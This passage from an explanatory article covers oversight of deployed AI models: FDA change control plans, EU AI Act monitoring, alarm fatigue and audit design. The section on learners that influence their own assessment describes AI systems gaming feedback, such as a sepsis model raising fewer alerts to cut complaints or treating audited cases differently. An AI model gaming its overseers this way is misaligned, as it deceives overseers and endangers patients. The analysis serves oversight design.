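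| Revert to an earlier version | A recent update damaged the model | The earlier version may not fit current conditions |
| Permit learning | The world has changed and the new data are sound | The model learns a fault, or the effects of its own decisions |

It makes sense to let people close to the system, such as a shift supervisor, freeze it or switch it off, and to let a group permit learning only after confirming the cause. A supervisor can lift a mistaken freeze the next morning, but undoing what a model has learned from bad data is harder, and harm to patients may be irreversible. This arrangement assumes that the fallback is tolerable, which is not the case on an aircraft that needs its adaptive controller to stay stable.

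Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, an organisation that has reason to think a high-risk system it uses presents a risk must suspend the system's use and inform the supplier and the authorities. Suppliers must also design such systems so that a person can interrupt them safely.

### US change control plans

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires manufacturers to submit a new application for changes that could significantly affect a medical device's safety. A December 2022 law exempts changes that the FDA has approved in advance in a predetermined change control plan. The current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their expected effects.

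In an example from the December 2024 version of the FDA's guidance, a manufacturer wants to retrain software that detects when intensive-care patients become unstable. Under the manufacturer's plan, a new version can go into use without a new application if false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within a stated margin of the original device's. In a second scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new application to advertise this, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

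The plan should state what triggers retraining. The guidance's examples include observed drift, a fixed schedule and a certain amount of new data. The manufacturer has to test each new version against both the original and the latest one, using data kept separate from training. The manufacturer should also explain how newer records will replace old ones, so that the tests reflect current patients. If a version fails and the manufacturer cannot fix the problem, it must record the failure and leave the change out.

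Plans can include automatic updates. The FDA suggests that manufacturers define limits on how much these can change the device, and asks whether there are criteria for rolling an update back. It also recommends telling users what has changed and how the device now performs, which gives hospitals the advance notice they need for their own monitoring.

The guidance lets manufacturers choose the detector and sets no statistic, threshold, sample size or maximum delay. It recommends that manufacturers without a plan for monitoring real-world performance explain why they do not need one. Although the recommendations are not binding, an approved plan is, and departing from that plan can make the device illegal to sell.

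A change control plan governs changes to the device, not changes in the world. If a hospital's patients change and a fixed model's error doubles, nobody has modified the device, so the plan may never apply. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, the FDA addresses this problem separately in its 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, which discusses monitoring plans to detect data drift. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027. In August 2026 the agency also asked for comments on how to monitor medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026).

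RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed a separate regulatory framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He argues against both regulating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has a broader monitoring requirement, but it does not yet apply. It requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its maker, to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life and to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The duty does not depend on anyone modifying the system, so it covers a model that stays the same while its operating conditions change.

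A substantial modification requires a new assessment of the system. The 2024 text defines such a modification as a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance do not count. This is similar to the American approach, which also lets a maker agree on the limits of learning before deployment.

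Organisations that substantially modify another company's system, or repurpose it for a high-risk use, take on the provider's obligations under the EU AI Act (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). Before retraining a purchased credit model in response to an alarm, a bank should therefore check whether the maker's documentation allows for it.

The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, one reason was that the technical standards were late. Only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by then.

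| | US change control plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Position in December 2026 | Available now, at the manufacturer's choice | Applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I |
| What the maker must detect | The plan's own triggers for retraining, and any new version that fails its tests | Any failure to keep meeting the Act's requirements |
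| Learning allowed without new approval | Changes that the plan lists and the maker tests as agreed | Changes that the provider specified in the original assessment |
| What the rules leave to the maker | The detector, its threshold and the acceptable delay | The same choices, until more standards appear |

Under the 2024 text of the EU rules, most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are covered only after a significant change to their design. A model that nobody updates could therefore stay outside the monitoring requirement even as its operating conditions change.

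### Delay and alarm fatigue

People can be too slow to detect a change before the system learns from bad data. An exponential average with step 0.05 learns a broken thermometer's error within about 60 readings, long before auditors have collected 446 labels. People therefore have to approve a fast learner's updates before they take effect. The learner can prepare an updated version in the background while a tested version stays in use, and people decide whether to switch.

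Requiring human approval for each new version prevents the system from learning a fault, but it prolongs the errors after a real change, because the old version stays in use until the approval. Advance notice and targeted audits shorten this delay. Where one mistake could be fatal, neither is fast enough, and the system needs a fallback that does not depend on detecting the change.

Too many alarms can also overwhelm the people who have to check them. A hospital that tests 20 inputs to each of 50 models every day at the 1% level can expect 10 false alarms a day. If its staff can investigate only two, a real alarm has about a one in five chance of being investigated that day. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* quotes Karandeep Singh, who worked on the count of sepsis alerts, as warning that even well-resourced hospitals can respond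 to only a limited number of alerts.

The best approach is to set the alarm thresholds according to how many alarms staff can check. Making false alarms rarer delays detection less than one might expect. In the audit example, making them ten times rarer adds about 111 labels to the delay, or less than six days.

Silencing a model's own alerts is riskier, because nurses cannot report a problem with alerts they never see. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a study of 227,091 hospital stays, recommends silencing strategies because the second version of Epic's model still produces many false alerts. A hospital that silences some alerts should keep recording them and include them in its audits.

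### Overseers who see only the system's data

A person who watches a dashboard built from the model's inputs and outputs has no more information than an automatic monitor, so the limit on input tests applies to them too. Experience may help them interpret a visible change, but they can't use it to detect a change that doesn't appear in the data.

Overseers can also lose their independence gradually. Finlayson and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists who relied too heavily on software for reading mammograms became less sensitive to disease themselves. If clinicians come to expect the model's answer, their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right.

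This objection is decisive if overseers only approve the system's own reports, but weaker if they use blind audits, notices from other departments or separate instruments. An operator can test an oversight process by imagining a specific hidden change, such as a disease that produces the same readings but needs a different treatment, and asking who would find out and how.

### Learners that influence their own assessment

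A system that learns from its overseers' feedback can make that feedback more favorable without doing better work. For example, OpenAI used user ratings both to train GPT-4o and to judge it. Similarly, a sepsis model that adjusted itself to reduce complaints could succeed by raising fewer alerts and missing more patients.

Keeping audit results out of the training data is only a partial solution. Suppose a team has 20 candidate versions, each with a true error rate of 10%, and chooses the one with the fewest errors on 400 audited cases. If the versions make independent mistakes, the chosen version will appear to have an error rate of about 7% by chance alone. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this kind of bias when they reuse test data. The simplest protection is to use a fresh sample for the final check. Auditors should also choose cases at random after the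 system has acted, so that the system can't treat audited cases differently.

The system can also affect the labels by changing the outcomes they record. If an alert leads a doctor to treat an infection early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the audit will count a useful alert as a false one. Retraining on such labels would teach the model to stop warning about the patients it helps most. Hiding the alerts for a small random group of patients would reveal the effect but might deny them useful warnings, so it is easier to justify when nobody yet knows whether the alerts help. If a system continues to learn, the 2024 text of the AI Act requires its maker to reduce the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs, but lets the maker choose the method.

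### How well people monitor in practice

The available evidence suggests that most organisations do much less than this. Dolin and colleagues report a shortage of surveillance plans, and according to the multicentre study, many health systems adopt sepsis models without first validating them on their own patients. Without that validation, they have no baseline for detecting a decline.

Change control plans are also uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports them for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, and 15 of these were in radiology. A maker that never intends to change its device does not need a plan, so the low figure does not by itself show neglect.

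Some manufacturers have used their plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the targets for sensitivity and specificity set for the original and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. This is evidence that a manufacturer can make a planned update under agreed rules. It is little help in judging whether unplanned changes can be detected, because the device does not learn while in use.

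Hospitals that want to monitor particular groups of patients often lack a published baseline. Of the 168 device summaries from 2024, 73 reported the sex of the patients in the data and only 26 reported race or ethnicity. A hospital using a device whose summary omits this information would have to audit enough of its own patients in each group to establish a normal error rate before it could tell whether that rate had risen.
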